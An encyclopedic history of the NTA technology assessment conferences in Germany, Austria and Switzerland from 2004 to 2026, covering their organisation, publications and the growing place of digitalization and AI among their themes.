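# The NTA conferences of the German-language technology assessment network, 2004 to 2026

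## What are the NTA conferences, and who organises them?

The NTA conferences are the scientific meetings of the Netzwerk Technikfolgenabschätzung (Network for Technology Assessment, NTA). The network links people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who study the consequences of new technology and advise politicians on them. The first conference took place in Berlin in November 2004 and the twelfth in Regensburg in September 2026. They are usually about two years apart, and a member institute hosts each one. Most talks are in German, and a book of selected papers normally follows.

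### Technology assessment and its institutes

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible consequences of a technology, with the aim of informing political and public decisions. In *Diskursive TA* (Discursive TA), Ortwin Renn writes that TA should systematically and scientifically identify and evaluate the technical, environmental, economic, social, cultural and psychological effects to expect when people develop, produce and use a technology. He concedes that this covers everything technology can influence. In practice, the intended audience narrows the field. *Vordenken* (Thinking Ahead, 2012), NTA's call for papers for the fifth conference, describes TA as a service to political decision-makers in which researchers look early for intended and unintended consequences, supply arguments and make recommendations, while politics and society remain responsible for settling conflicts.

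One example of this work is a study by the Swiss centre TA-SWISS on robots in health and social care, which covered Paro, a robot seal that serves patients as a companion. TA-SWISS asked what the seal contributes to care rather than just whether it works. According to ITAS's *Annual NTA meeting*, a report on the network's 2015 gathering, such robots assist carers but take over no tasks of their own, and Paro affected only the communication between patient and carer. This finding would be useful to a health minister hoping to save on nursing staff.

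The idea of technology assessment came from the United States. TA-SWISS's *Struktur und Organisation von TA-Institutionen im internationalen Vergleich* (Structure and Organisation of TA Institutions in International Comparison) traces it to a 1966 report in which a subcommittee of the House of Representatives demanded an early warning system for the harmful effects of technology. Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and cut off its funding in 1995, when the office had a permanent staff of about 140. None of the European offices modelled on it ever reached that size.

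In the German-speaking countries, the institutes differ mainly in how close they are to parliament. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) is the closest. Parliamentary groups propose its topics, and a committee of about forty members of parliament decides on them. The Bundestag has paid for the work since 1990, but the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), runs the office under a contract.

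The Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna grew out of a small working group of 1985 and is part of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. It chooses its own topics, and its government clients have traditionally been ministries more than parliament. TA-SWISS in Bern began in 1992 as a programme of the Swiss science council and became an independent foundation in 2016. It has about nine staff, some of them part-time, and a steering committee that takes the political agenda into account when choosing topics. A fifth institution, the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI), also appears in the conference programmes. It is an applied-research institute, also in Karlsruhe. OTH Regensburg (2026) lists Diana Schneider, a researcher at Fraunhofer ISI, as a keynote speaker for the 2026 conference.

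### The founding in 2004

By 2004 the field had plenty of institutes, but three of its professors, Armin Grunwald of ITAS, Alfons Bora of Bielefeld University and Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart, thought the community had split into specialisms and talked too little among itself. They called on colleagues to form a network, and about twenty people from a wide range of institutions responded. The group founded the "Netzwerk TA" in Berlin on 24 November 2004, at a meeting that also opened its first conference, according to the newsletter of ITA (Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung, 2004). The founders included Sergio Bellucci of TA-SWISS and Walter Peissl of ITA, so Germany, Austria and Switzerland were all represented.

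They wanted to improve the flow of information within the field and give TA a clearer profile as a science in its own right. They also wanted to develop quality criteria for TA research, work on concepts and methods, and identify new topics on which politicians might need advice. Supporting junior researchers was especially important to them.

The network's structure was to stay as light as possible. Scientists and practitioners could join as individuals or as institutions. The initiators would give some initial help, a team of seven would act as first point of contact, and a website would serve as infrastructure. Everything else had to come from the members. Peissl, who wrote the newsletter report, called this a "great self-experiment" in how much energy the community had for organising itself. He was optimistic about the outcome, as might be expected of a founding member.

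In the long run the founders had a more formal organisation in mind, a "Wissenschaftliche Gesellschaft für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung" (Scientific Society for Technology Assessment), but nobody seems to have founded it. In the summer of 2026 the field's journal, TATuP, still announced the Regensburg meeting as the twelfth conference of the "Netzwerk", organised by a member institute (*TA Focus*, 2026). The plan for a yearly conference did not last either. The network did grow, though, and around 2020 TA-SWISS counted 40 institutional and about 250 personal members.

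### Who does the work

At a meeting in Bielefeld on 25 April 2005, the coordination team and two of the founders agreed that the team was the network's acting body. The advisory board, which consisted of the founding members, would help with organisation, for example at the yearly members' meetings. *Netzwerk TA* (2005), a notice in the journal Technikfolgenabschätzung – Theorie und Praxis (now TATuP), lists seven people on the team, including one each from ITA and TA-SWISS. It adds that anyone interested in the work could join the team.

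The same notice sorts events into three categories, according to how much the network has to do with them:

- **Events of general interest.** The organiser alone decides whether an event is relevant and announces it on the mailing list.
- **Events within the framework of the network.** The organiser also tells the coordination team, informally, that the event should run under the network's name, and the team has it put on the website. A workshop on TA methods at ITAS in March 2005 was the first of this kind.
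- **The network's own events.** The coordination team organises these alone or with a member institution. The conferences belong here.

This work doesn't require much of an office, and ITAS has very often done it. Its researcher Michael Decker was the team's contact person in 2005 and its spokesman in 2015, and he was still giving the team's report in 2024. The network's web portal, openTA, is also largely a Karlsruhe product. It offers news, a calendar, a publication service and a directory of members. *openTA* (Riehm 2014) describes it as a project that came out of one of the network's working groups, with three KIT institutions as partners and funding from the German Research Foundation. The journal has a smaller tie to the network. Two of the 80 pages in each issue belong to the member institutions (TATuP 2017).

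### A members' meeting is not a conference

The network also holds an annual members' meeting (Jahrestreffen), which is easy to confuse with the conferences. It is short, deals with the network's own business, and involves no submitted papers or resulting book. In November 2011, a year without a conference, the meeting took two hours at the Technical University of Berlin. The agenda, NTA's *Jahrestreffen 2011* (2011), lists reports from the coordination team, a working group and European partners, followed by a "marketplace" in which everyone present could briefly say what was on their mind in TA.

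In conference years the members can meet at the conference. They did so in Berlin in 2010 and again in May 2021, when the ninth conference had moved online; the agenda for the 2021 meeting is NTA's *(virtuelles) Jahrestreffen 2021* (2021). In 2024 they met for two hours in Vienna in June, on the first afternoon of TA24, a conference held by ITA. The programme, ITA's *Methoden für die Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024) (Methods for Technology Assessment), calls this members' meeting the "NTA Jahrestagung", which sounds like a conference. The meeting's agenda included a preview of the network's own conference, NTA11, which followed in Berlin in November.

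### How a conference comes about

The first step in organising a conference is finding a host, and institutes volunteer for this role. At the 2015 members' meeting, participants thanked the EA European Academy of Technology and Innovation Assessment for offering to host the seventh conference in Bonn. An anniversary often encourages an institute to host. The EA European Academy turned twenty in the year of its conference, as did TA-SWISS when it hosted the fifth in Bern in 2012.

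The call for papers for the Bern conference sets out the remaining steps in full. The organisers chose a theme, TA in the service of a pluralist politics, and broke it down into seven questions. One was how TA, with its long view of the future, can fit the shorter cycles of politics. Anyone who wanted to speak had until 29 May to send an abstract of about 500 words, in German or English. A scientific board of six then judged the submissions. Its members included Bellucci of TA-SWISS, Decker of ITAS and two researchers from ITA, so people in the field were largely reviewing one another's work. This board served only the Bern conference and is separate from the network's advisory board of 2005. Applicants were to hear by 29 June whether they had been accepted and in what form they would present.

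The conference followed in late October. The call gives the dates as 29 to 31 October, while *Was denkt sich die TA?* (What Is TA Thinking?), a report written after the event (Brand 2012), gives 30 October to 1 November. The last step was the book, in which the organisers promised to include the selected contributions.

The procedure has changed little since. According to NTA's *Gesellschaftlicher Wandel durch Künstliche Intelligenz?* (Social Change through Artificial Intelligence?), the organisers of the Regensburg conference first invited proposals for whole sessions, due by 30 April 2026, and then abstracts for talks and posters, due by 14 June. Submission and review ran through conference software. Authors had little more than three months between the last deadline and the opening, compared with five in 2012. The organisers were also more cautious about promising a book, saying that selected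 conference papers "should" appear later.

### Junior researchers and the poster session

The conferences addressed the founders' concern for junior researchers mainly through poster sessions. In Berlin in 2004, the organisers planned the session for newcomers, but it also included some authors whose papers had passed review but did not fit among the 33 talks. This made the session livelier, and presumably less of a protected space. In 2012, the organisers again intended the posters for junior researchers in particular, and gave each presenter two minutes at the start to attract an audience. The 2026 call invites posters from anyone and does not single out newcomers.

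### Who pays

The conferences' funding is harder to trace than their procedure. The network was built to run cheaply, so the host probably bears most of the cost of a conference, and the usual hosts are largely publicly funded. TA-SWISS is wholly state-funded, and about two thirds of ITA's budget comes from the Austrian science ministry. Participants do not necessarily pay. TAB's *Politikberatungskompetenzen heute* (2024) (Policy Advice Skills Today) announced free admission to NTA11, which ITAS organised in 2024.

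The German research ministry has taken part in the conferences mainly by sending guest speakers. Its state secretary, Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, opened the plenary session in 2004 and called TA a strategic element of research policy. Twenty years later, the programme for the Berlin conference listed Nicole Burkhardt of the same ministry on a panel about what government expects from scientific advice (NTA, 2024). Sending speakers shows the ministry's interest but does not make it the sponsor of the series.

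### The other conferences, in Vienna

ITA's own conferences are older than the network and began with TA01 in 2001. Their number stands for the year, so TA24 was the 2024 conference rather than the twenty-fourth, whereas NTA conferences are numbered in sequence. ITA alone runs the Vienna series, choosing the theme and inviting people from the field, usually for a day or two around the beginning of June.

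The two series have held two joint conferences, which the event archive on ITA's *NTA7 Conference* page lists as NTA3-TA08 and NTA6-TA14. Both count in each series. TA24 counts only in the Vienna series, although the network's members met there. Its papers also appeared separately, in a volume from the publisher Springer VS that TATuP's *TA Focus* (2026) presented as the result of ITA's annual conference. The Vienna series continues, and ITA's *Aktuelle Veranstaltungen* (Current Events) already lists a date for TA27.

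### The book series

The NTA volumes usually appear in the series "Gesellschaft – Technik – Umwelt. Neue Folge" (Society – Technology – Environment. New Series), which ITAS and Grunwald edit and which is also older than the network. The record for *Gesellschaft-Technik-Umwelt* in the Japanese library catalogue CiNii begins in 2002 with Grunwald's introduction to TA, published by Edition Sigma. *Technology Assessment in der Weltgesellschaft* (2007) (Technology Assessment in World Society), the book of the second conference, is volume 10. By volume 18, *Responsible Innovation* (2015), the publisher was Nomos in Baden-Baden, and the Regensburg organisers give the imprint as Nomos/Edition Sigma.

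The series that includes the conference books also contains much else, such as a volume on the long-term monitoring of nuclear waste. The volume numbers do not strictly follow the order of publication. The nuclear waste book, published in 2022, is number 21, but the book of the eighth conference, *Gesellschaftliche Transformationen* (2021) (Social Transformations), is number 22 and came out a year earlier. inlibra, the online library that carries the series, lists 24 titles on its *Gesellschaft – Technik – Umwelt* page. The edited volumes from 2022, 2024 and 2025 are free to read, while those from 2015 to 2021 are behind a paywall.

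## What did the first seven conferences discuss, and where did computing come in?

The first seven NTA conferences had themes broad enough to cover almost any technology, and none was devoted to computing. Individual talks dealt with computing topics, such as data retention in 2004 and government identity management in 2010. Artificial intelligence came up once in these early years, in the title of the panel discussion that opened the first conference.

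| Conference | Year and place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| NTA1 | 2004, Berlin | Technology in a fragile world |
| NTA2 | 2006, Berlin | Technology assessment in world society |
| NTA3 | 2008, Vienna | Technology governance |
| NTA4 | 2010, Berlin | A systems view of innovation |
| NTA5 | 2012, Bern | Thinking ahead, along and after |
| NTA6 | 2014, Vienna | Responsible innovation |
| NTA7 | 2016, Bonn | Mastering grand challenges |

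### Berlin 2004: artificial intelligence as human self-design

The first conference, "Technik in einer fragilen Welt" (Technology in a Fragile World), ran from 24 to 26 November 2004. The organisers had planned for about 80 people and about 150 came, according to TAB (2004). They had to turn down some proposed talks, even though they ran three sections in parallel. The sections covered the fragility of the individual, the fragility of society, and how to design technology under such conditions. The theme reflected a conflict between scientific progress, the growing autonomy of individuals and the need for political regulation.

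Ortwin Renn chaired the opening panel, "Neuer schöner Mensch?" (roughly, Brave New Human?), whose subtitle referred to the possibilities and limits of shaping humans through genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. According to Walter Peissl's report in the newsletter of the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung, the speakers agreed that humans have shaped themselves throughout their cultural history. Nature had so far kept this self-design within narrow limits, which people were now about to overcome. That would give them new options but also unsettle their understanding of what a human being is.

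On this view, AI belongs beside genetic engineering as a way for people to alter themselves. A machine that sorts job applications or writes texts would not have fitted the question. AI may also have been the smaller part of the discussion. Peissl lists three controversies: stem cell research, the genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and neuroprosthetics (devices connected to the nervous system). Only the last has much to do with computing.

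The panel said that TA should document the basic ethical positions and how they shift, and assess the particular measures and therapies on offer. The speakers conceded that moral and ideological convictions usually dominate the big debates, but they still thought TA could give politicians the knowledge they needed, which holds up whatever one's standpoint. The section on the fragility of the individual returned to these topics the next day.

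ITA contributed a talk on privacy, a topic much closer to the computing of the time. In the same newsletter, Johann Čas summarised the talk's argument that law and technology both offered adequate protection, but that governments were weakening the legal protections and hardly anyone used the technical tools.

The legal part concerned traffic data, the records of who communicates with whom, when, where and for how long. The rules strictly forbade companies to keep such data longer than they needed to provide or bill a service. But a 2002 EU directive let member states restrict the rights it contained, and governments were using this to plan a general duty to store the data for long periods. Čas compared the plan to tackling drink-driving by forcing every driver to drink. He accepted surveillance where there was a concrete suspicion, but argued that storing everyone's data would turn all citizens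 into potential offenders and displace the presumption of innocence.

Technical tools for protecting one's own privacy already existed, but few people knew of them and they were hard to use. Čas compared them to airbags that leave the factory switched off. A driver who switched one on would then be suspected of planning to speed.

### Berlin 2006: globalisation brings computing in

The second conference, from 22 to 24 November 2006, was about what happens to TA when technology crosses national borders. Armin Grunwald's *Editorial* (2006) in the network's journal explains the choice of topic. TA had developed by advising national and regional institutions, while technology now emerged in worldwide networks, such as those behind open source software or the Human Genome Project. Grunwald warned that TA would become provincial and lose importance if it failed to adapt. He considered information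 and communication technology the most topical case, because the global economy depended on the internet and mobile technology, and their risks affected large parts of the world at once, with no regional trial beforehand.

About 140 people attended, and the programme had 30 talks. Seven institutes planned the event together, according to the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung's *ITA-News* (2006). The poster for *Technology Assessment in der Weltgesellschaft* lists ITAS as the organiser and acknowledges support from the German research ministry, which also funded the 2010 conference.

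Klaus Töpfer, who had just left his post as head of the UN Environment Programme, gave the opening lecture, on the environment. He pointed out that in cities such as Nairobi, leaks and theft kept about half the piped water from reaching consumers. A lack of technology was not the cause.

Computing came to the fore in the sections. Going by titles and abstracts, nine of the 27 section talks dealt with computers or networks. That made it the largest single field, well ahead of nanotechnology, biotechnology and energy with two or three talks each. The programme of *Technology Assessment in der Weltgesellschaft* included these:

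- Georg Aichholzer of ITA on e-government, the online provision of public services, as a global project that was developing differently from country to country.
- Thomas Petermann and Constanze Scherz on biometrics at borders, and how politics had produced a global technology of control.
- Karsten Weber on the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to computing, which his title proposed to close "locally, not globally".
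- Walter Peissl on privacy as a problem that crosses borders.

Some of this came out of work for parliaments. Petermann, for instance, co-wrote a 2002 report on biometric identification for the Bundestag. The institutes were therefore doing more work on computing than the conference themes suggest.

Other speakers were interested in how networks affect society and the state. In the abstracts for *Technology Assessment in der Weltgesellschaft*, Michael Latzer argued that media and telecommunications were merging into one digital sector, in which the nation state was losing influence to private companies. He expected the sector to become harder to steer as it grew more complex. Robert Bichler and Celina Raffl planned to analyse sites such as MySpace. They suspected that online communities could offset some of the individualism that critics blamed on the new media.

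Of all the abstracts, Jörg Potthast's comes closest to showing how computing is used in an organisation. He had studied a crisis in baggage handling at Heathrow and Charles de Gaulle airports, and found that new information technology increased the effort needed to coordinate new and older systems. When something went wrong, staff searched for causes across the whole network but also looked for a person to blame. None of the remedies he examined resolved the tension between these two responses.

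The talk closest to the 2004 panel was by Christiane Quendt, Torsten Fleischer and Michael Rader on "converging technologies", the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They asked whether governments' visions had led to any research programmes.

Alfons Bora, Stephan Bröchler and Michael Decker edited the proceedings, which Edition Sigma published in 2007. The volume has 527 pages and more than 50 contributions besides the two introductory ones (TAB 2007). There were far fewer talks, so the editors evidently also drew on other material, perhaps the posters.

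### The working group on information technology

The network had a working group on information and communication technology from the start, but it looked after the network's own infrastructure rather than studying the consequences of computing. *Brief Nr. 30* (2006), an issue of TAB's newsletter, reports that the group first set up a web server and an open mailing list. By November 2006 the list had more than 250 subscribers, while the network had just over 150 personal members. Subscribers used the list mostly to announce publications and events or to look for partners, and now and then they argued about the strategy and methods of TA.

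In April 2006 the group, whose spokesman was Ulrich Riehm of ITAS, invited people who had built networks in other disciplines to a meeting in Berlin. It then drew up a list of projects, including a search engine for the network, an open-access server for TA publications, a database of reviews, and a common feed for the member institutes' news. At the 2006 conference it presented a paper on improving communication within the network and building a shared pool of topics. Some of these ideas resemble what the openTA portal later offered.

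Two other groups that met at the same conference did deal with the subject matter of TA. One, founded in September 2005, worked on governance. The other was new and worked on crops, including genetically modified ones. Computing was the largest field on that year's programme but had no group of its own.

### Vienna 2008: who steers technology?

The governance group's subject became the theme of the third conference, "Technology Governance – Der Beitrag der Technikfolgenabschätzung" (The Contribution of Technology Assessment). ITA hosted it in Vienna from 28 to 30 May 2008, jointly with its own annual conference, and about 120 people came. The organisers wanted to know which actors influence the development, spread and use of technology, and how. In their call for papers, they aimed to strengthen TA without either a naive faith in steering or the assumption that TA has no political effect.

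The two opening speakers were doubtful about steering technology. Franz Josef Radermacher of the University of Ulm thought technology kept advancing while political institutions did not. A new bypass meant to relieve traffic, for example, attracts more of it. He thought the remedy for such effects was governance above the nation state. Stefan Kuhlmann of the University of Twente held that any attempt to steer technology rationally was bound to fail because the forces at work are too hard to understand. He proposed bringing practitioners, theorists and politicians together on a common "dance floor" instead.

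Computing had its own session with two talks, which Schleisiek, Dieckhoff and colleagues (2008) summarised in *Technology Governance*. Susanne Giesecke and Thomas Länger described threats to data protection from search engines, among other things. They expected little from nation states or the EU. They placed their hopes in politically active users and technical self-protection, although Čas had explained four years earlier why so few people used self-protection tools.

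Riehm spoke about One Laptop per Child, a project to supply children in poorer countries with cheap computers. He focused more on who ran the project and how than on the computers themselves. The project fitted none of the known models of governance, its steering methods contradicted its own programme, and it had limited resources and skills for the task. He therefore doubted that anyone could steer it or that it would succeed.

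The three talks in the nanotechnology session were more practical. Fleischer presented "evidence maps", which set out what researchers know about the health risks of synthetic nanoparticles and where they disagree. Ulrich Fiedeler introduced NanoTrust, an Austrian project that collected similar findings for the public and answered questions about risks. Anna Schleisiek had followed nine teams of materials researchers to see how they dealt with their funders' demands.

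In the session on biotechnology, Mathias Boysen described a research network that was trying to make better foods from rapeseed. Consumer focus groups had given the network their views and had some influence on its course. The talks on energy covered fuel cells for the city of Graz and European support for plant-based fuels. In these fields TA researchers could report on projects they had a part in, whereas the two talks on computing were rather gloomy assessments from outside.

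### Too many topics?

Participants began to worry about the range of subjects. In the 2006 closing session, they mainly discussed how much the presentations, and the approaches to TA behind them, varied. Schleisiek and colleagues write that the 2008 papers lacked a common thread, and that participants in the closing session called for a sharper focus on the organisers' question.

The same report ends by calling the breadth of the approaches the most impressive thing about the conference. People from ITAS wrote it, so this is partly the network's judgement of itself, but it matches what the organisers had wanted from the beginning. After the first conference, TAB listed the fields that the network hoped to unite, from practical ethics to systems analysis and risk research, and argued that their diversity could be a source of inspiration and cooperation. The call for the 2008 conference asked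 for experience from as many fields of technology and types of TA project as possible.

Both sides had a point. A young network that wanted to end the field's fragmentation could hardly begin by excluding people, but the breadth had a drawback, as computing shows. On the Friday morning of the 2006 conference, Aichholzer's talk on e-government and the one on biometrics at borders began at the same time in different rooms, so nobody could hear both in full, though both were about governments and their citizens' data.

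### Berlin 2010: a systems view

The fourth conference was again in Berlin, from 24 to 26 November 2010. According to Netzwerk TA's *Der Systemblick auf Innovation* (2010) (A Systems View of Innovation), it was meant to show what TA gains by looking at whole systems, and what this could contribute to technology design and innovation policy. The opening evening marked TAB's twentieth anniversary. The next day had 36 talks in three parallel sections, on infrastructure, key technologies and the methods of systems analysis.

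The talks varied widely despite the conference's theme, and included biobanks, new binders for cement and how passengers experience a journey. Energy was now the largest field, with about eight talks on topics such as high-voltage grids, the storage and balancing of renewable power, and small energy systems in Sri Lanka. Nanotechnology had four talks and plant biotechnology three.

Computing also had four, not counting borderline cases such as electronic textiles. Its share had fallen from a third in 2006 to a ninth, so it did not rise steadily towards the later conferences on digitalisation. The share depended a lot on the theme, since the internet had been a natural topic for a conference on globalisation, while a systems view was better suited to power grids.

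The four talks were spread over all three sections. Christoph Kaletka and Bastian Pelka proposed to start a technology assessment of Web 2.0, the sites whose users supply the content, by treating it as a social innovation. Aichholzer and Stefan Strauß examined government identity management, the systems a state uses to identify its citizens in electronic dealings. Karsten Weber discussed the limits of predicting and shaping mobile technology. Peissl spoke about data protection as a feature of design. The idea that engineers should build the protection in, so that users do not have to look for it, reads like an answer to the switched-off airbags of 2004.

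Several of these speakers had also been on the 2006 programme. Since then, Aichholzer had moved from e-government to identity management and Weber from the digital divide to mobile devices, while Peissl had stayed with privacy. A small group of regular speakers, several of them from ITA, thus kept computing on the agenda whatever the conference theme.

### Bern, Vienna and Bonn, 2012 to 2016

The next three conferences took their themes from politics and research policy. TA-SWISS hosted the fifth in Bern in 2012, under the title "Vordenken – mitdenken – nachdenken" (Thinking Ahead, Along and After). Its call for papers focused more on TA's relations with politicians than on particular technologies.

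The sixth conference, in Vienna in 2014, was again held jointly with ITA's conference. It dealt with responsible innovation, the idea that researchers and companies should consider the social consequences of a technology while still developing it. The idea was an opportunity and a threat for TA, since others were now promoting under a new name much of what TA had long done. The proceedings, *Responsible Innovation*, followed in 2015.

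Robotics came up between conferences, when members at their 2015 meeting heard about the TA-SWISS study of care robots, such as a robot seal for patients. This was a very different topic from the redesign of human beings, which the panel had debated in 2004.

The EA European Academy hosted the seventh conference in Bonn in 2016. Its theme was "grand challenges", a research policy term for problems such as climate change and ageing populations. The organisers asked what TA could contribute to addressing them.

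## How did digitalization become a main theme between 2018 and 2024?

At the eighth NTA conference, in 2018, digitalization was still one example of social change among several. It became the main theme of the ninth and tenth conferences, which covered its effects on democracy and culture. The eleventh, in 2024, was about advising politicians, and participants discussed AI both as a technology whose consequences TA researchers study and as a tool for the researchers' own work.

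| Conference | Date and place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| NTA8 | November 2018, Karlsruhe | Social transformations |
| NTA9 | May 2021, online | Digitalization and democracy |
| NTA10 | 2022, Bern | Culture and digitalization |
| NTA11 | November 2024, Berlin | Policy advice in times of crisis |

### Karlsruhe 2018: studying change or bringing it about

Fraunhofer ISI hosted the eighth conference from 6 to 8 November 2018. In its title, the organisers asked whether social transformations are an "object or task" of TA. They used "transformation" to mean a deep rebuilding of social structures and habits. Such changes in energy, transport and farming aimed at sustainability, while digitalization was the organisers' main example of a change driven by technology and markets.

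In the abstract book, *Gesellschaftliche Transformationen*, the organisers describe most TA as analytical research done from a distance to advise political decision-makers. Researchers set out the opportunities and risks of a change and consider whether society could accept it. TA could instead actively help steer the change, but might then have to adopt the political goals behind it. The organisers ask how far TA could do so and remain critical.

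Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt proposed TA as "participating research". Armin Grunwald discussed the honest broker, an adviser who lays out the options without pushing one of them, and asked how transformative TA can and should be. Karsten Weber spoke about the limits of what society can shape.

Politicians can easily ignore researchers who observe from a distance, but researchers who join in lose standing with everyone who rejects the goal. Joining in is even harder with digitalization because it has no agreed goal comparable to the climate targets that parliaments have adopted and researchers can work towards. Anyone who wants to help shape digitalization must therefore first say which direction it should take.

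Speakers at later conferences gave some sobering reports on "real-world labs", where researchers and residents try out changes in everyday settings. Stefan Böschen concluded that such labs often reproduce the hierarchies of scientific research, according to the book of the ninth conference, *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Demokratie* (Digitalization and the Future of Democracy) by Bogner, Decker and colleagues (2022). In 2024 Marius Albiez and colleagues described how the labs' guiding idea had shifted from sustainable development towards energy technology and innovation, according to Dähms's *Meeting report* (2025), so the researchers taking part evidently did not control the labs' direction.

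Digital technology was a minor theme in the 2018 programme. Judging by their titles, two of the 15 sessions dealt with it, one on information and communication technology and one on automated driving. These two sessions included seven of the 45 titled talks, on topics such as cybersecurity and data protection. Three talks from other sessions could also be counted, on smart cities, information management in power grids and the LOTA software.

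No title mentioned AI or algorithms, but all three talks on driving had "automated", "autonomous" or "autonomy" in their titles. Two of these talks addressed questions about AI: who is responsible for such vehicles, and whether anyone can predict and control what they do. LOTA was the only case where the software was clearly a tool for the assessors. Lorenz Hilty presented it as a way to make values explicit when citizens take part in TA.

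### Online 2021: digitalization and democracy

ITA hosted the ninth conference, "Digital, direkt, demokratisch?" (Digital, Direct, Democratic?), from 10 to 12 May 2021. ITA's *Deep fakes and online manipulation* (2021) describes it as the institute's twentieth annual conference, so it was a joint event like those of 2008 and 2014. The call for papers, *Digital, direkt, demokratisch?* from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), still gave the Technical University of Vienna as the venue. Its deadline was 1 February 2020, which suggests that the organisers had first planned the conference for that year and postponed it because of the pandemic.

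The conference was eventually held online because of the pandemic, which also gave participants new topics. Members discussed what TA should study after Covid. Christoph Konrath and Franziska Bereuter examined how parliaments had moved their work online and warned that transparency, pluralism and representation could suffer.

The organisers chose the theme because views of how digitalization affects democracy had changed. Until recently, they wrote, it had been seen as strengthening democracy, since online participation makes it easier to debate and vote. People now worried that campaigns manipulated elections with personally targeted messages and automated accounts, that a few large companies set the rules online, and that hate and false reports helped populists. The theme also mattered for TA itself, which arose to support democratic decisions, and the organisers wondered whether it could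 exist in an undemocratic state.

AI came up once in the call, in a question about whether people can still see themselves as autonomous, or at least decisive, in an age of big data and AI. In the introduction to the book, Bogner and colleagues discussed the European Commission's 2021 draft rules for AI, which singled out biometric identification and AI-supported decisions in hiring, health care and law enforcement as particularly dangerous. They saw the draft as a sign that Europe would not treat technology as inevitable, but thought EU rules still had gaps and came too slowly.

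Nomos published the book in 2022, with 20 chapters after the introduction. Two have "algorithms" in their titles.

#### Who decides what a fair algorithm is?

Marc Mölders wrote about software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, for use in US criminal proceedings. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that such software was biased against Black people. Mölders asked who should decide what counts as fair, and by what procedure. To find out, he followed the debate among researchers in the field, above all the work of Richard Berk.

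Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 80% of the future offenders in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each group. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend in the first group (20%) and 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can equalise all three rates.

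Berk and his co-authors concluded that choosing between kinds of fairness is a matter of values, law and politics, and that the people with a stake in the choice must make it. Programmers could then write the preference into the code. In a later paper, Berk and Ayya Elzarka offered an option they called "almost politically acceptable", in which developers would train the program only on data about white people, so that it treated every suspect as if they were white. This answers the common objection that Black Americans appear more often in the usual data because police check them more often.

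Rajiv Movva objected that all the data come from a biased justice system and that nobody can remove the bias by calculation. He suggested using algorithms to look for hidden patterns in judges' decisions instead, which would make the algorithm a tool of assessment rather than its object.

Mölders found many watchdogs. One of them, The Markup, paid a representative panel of 1,200 Americans to share data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. But he saw no agreement on the criteria. The technical experts, who critics often say should not decide such things alone, had asked for help, but politicians had not responded. He thought TA should contribute its expertise in procedures such as consensus conferences, in which lay people question specialists and reach a joint judgement. This is a sensible offer, though the participants would still face the same trade-off.

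#### How much is the algorithm to blame?

Drawing on several research projects, Florian Saurwein, Charlotte Spencer-Smith and Jaro Krieger-Lamina asked how far algorithms cause the risks that social media pose to democracy. Algorithms on these platforms select and order posts, filter out unwanted content and place advertising. They can do harm by making errors, amplifying content or enabling manipulation. But most of the risks also depend on regulation, business interests, platform design and user behaviour, so the three researchers divided responsibility among companies, developers, users and legislators.

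They also examined whom the media hold responsible. According to the conference report *Digital, direkt, demokratisch?* (Rose 2021), they found that the debate centres on the companies that run the platforms and hardly considers the technology.

Other speakers argued about digitalization as a whole. Gerda Falkner, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, expected digitalization to bring a political turning point if it continued on its present course. Alexander Bogner and Stefan Strauß held that it merely reinforced an older trend towards a politics of emotion and authenticity. Brigitte Huber thought people overrated the danger of filter bubbles, in which users see only what suits them, and argued that social media tend to politicise the young. Maria Pawelec pointed out that public debate linked deepfakes, or realistic fake videos, mainly to election manipulation, although they were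 hardly used for that in 2021.

Rose also mentions three contributions that treated AI as an object of assessment. Bareis thought TA could help with structural problems that the use of AI creates for the liberal state. Mader and Som dealt with the risks of AI in education, and Kulke and Wadephul with AI-based workplaces. None of the three became a chapter, so the book understates how much AI featured at the conference.

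### Bern 2022: digitalization and culture

The tenth conference was also about digitalization. Its title, according to TATuP (2023), was "Gestreamt, gelikt, flüchtig – schöne neue Kulturwelt?" (Streamed, Liked, Fleeting: A Brave New World of Culture?). TA-SWISS probably hosted it, since its head, Elisabeth Ehrensperger, presented the conference to the network's members in May 2021. Planning was therefore under way about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

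Streaming and "likes" are features of online platforms, so the theme extended the previous year's subject from politics to culture. The allusion to Aldous Huxley's novel also recalls the title of the 2004 opening panel.

### Berlin 2024: advice under time pressure

ITAS organised the eleventh conference in Berlin from 18 to 20 November 2024. It was about the skills that policy advisers need in times of "polycrises", connected crises that make one another worse, such as climate change and the weakening of democratic institutions. TA also had more competitors than before, including ethics councils, scientific academies and new institutes that specialise in AI.

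Politicians wanted advice quickly. Alena Buyx, reporting on her work in the German Ethics Council, paraphrased their request as a snappy solution, explained quickly and briefly. This pressure is one reason TA researchers were interested in generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In the conference's abstract book, *Politikberatungskompetenzen heute*, the organisers describe AI as a technology that could radically change whole areas of society, and also mention it as a possible tool for advisers. Judging by their titles, two of the 19 sessions were on AI, and the two formed one workshop.

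Several other contributions also treated AI as an object of assessment. The NTA programme lists a talk by Rafaela Cavalcanti de Alcântara on automated decisions in the welfare system and one by Narges Naraghi on debates about AI and discrimination against disabled people. Torsten Fleischer asked why Europe still had no driverless transport services in regular mixed traffic after more than ten years of regulatory preparation. He thought immature technology was not the only reason, given demonstrations elsewhere.

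According to Dähms, Grunwald remarked that the gradual disruption of the time illustrated how AI might take over from human rule. He also criticised decisions based on "digital determinism", the belief that digital technology follows its own course and society can only adapt.

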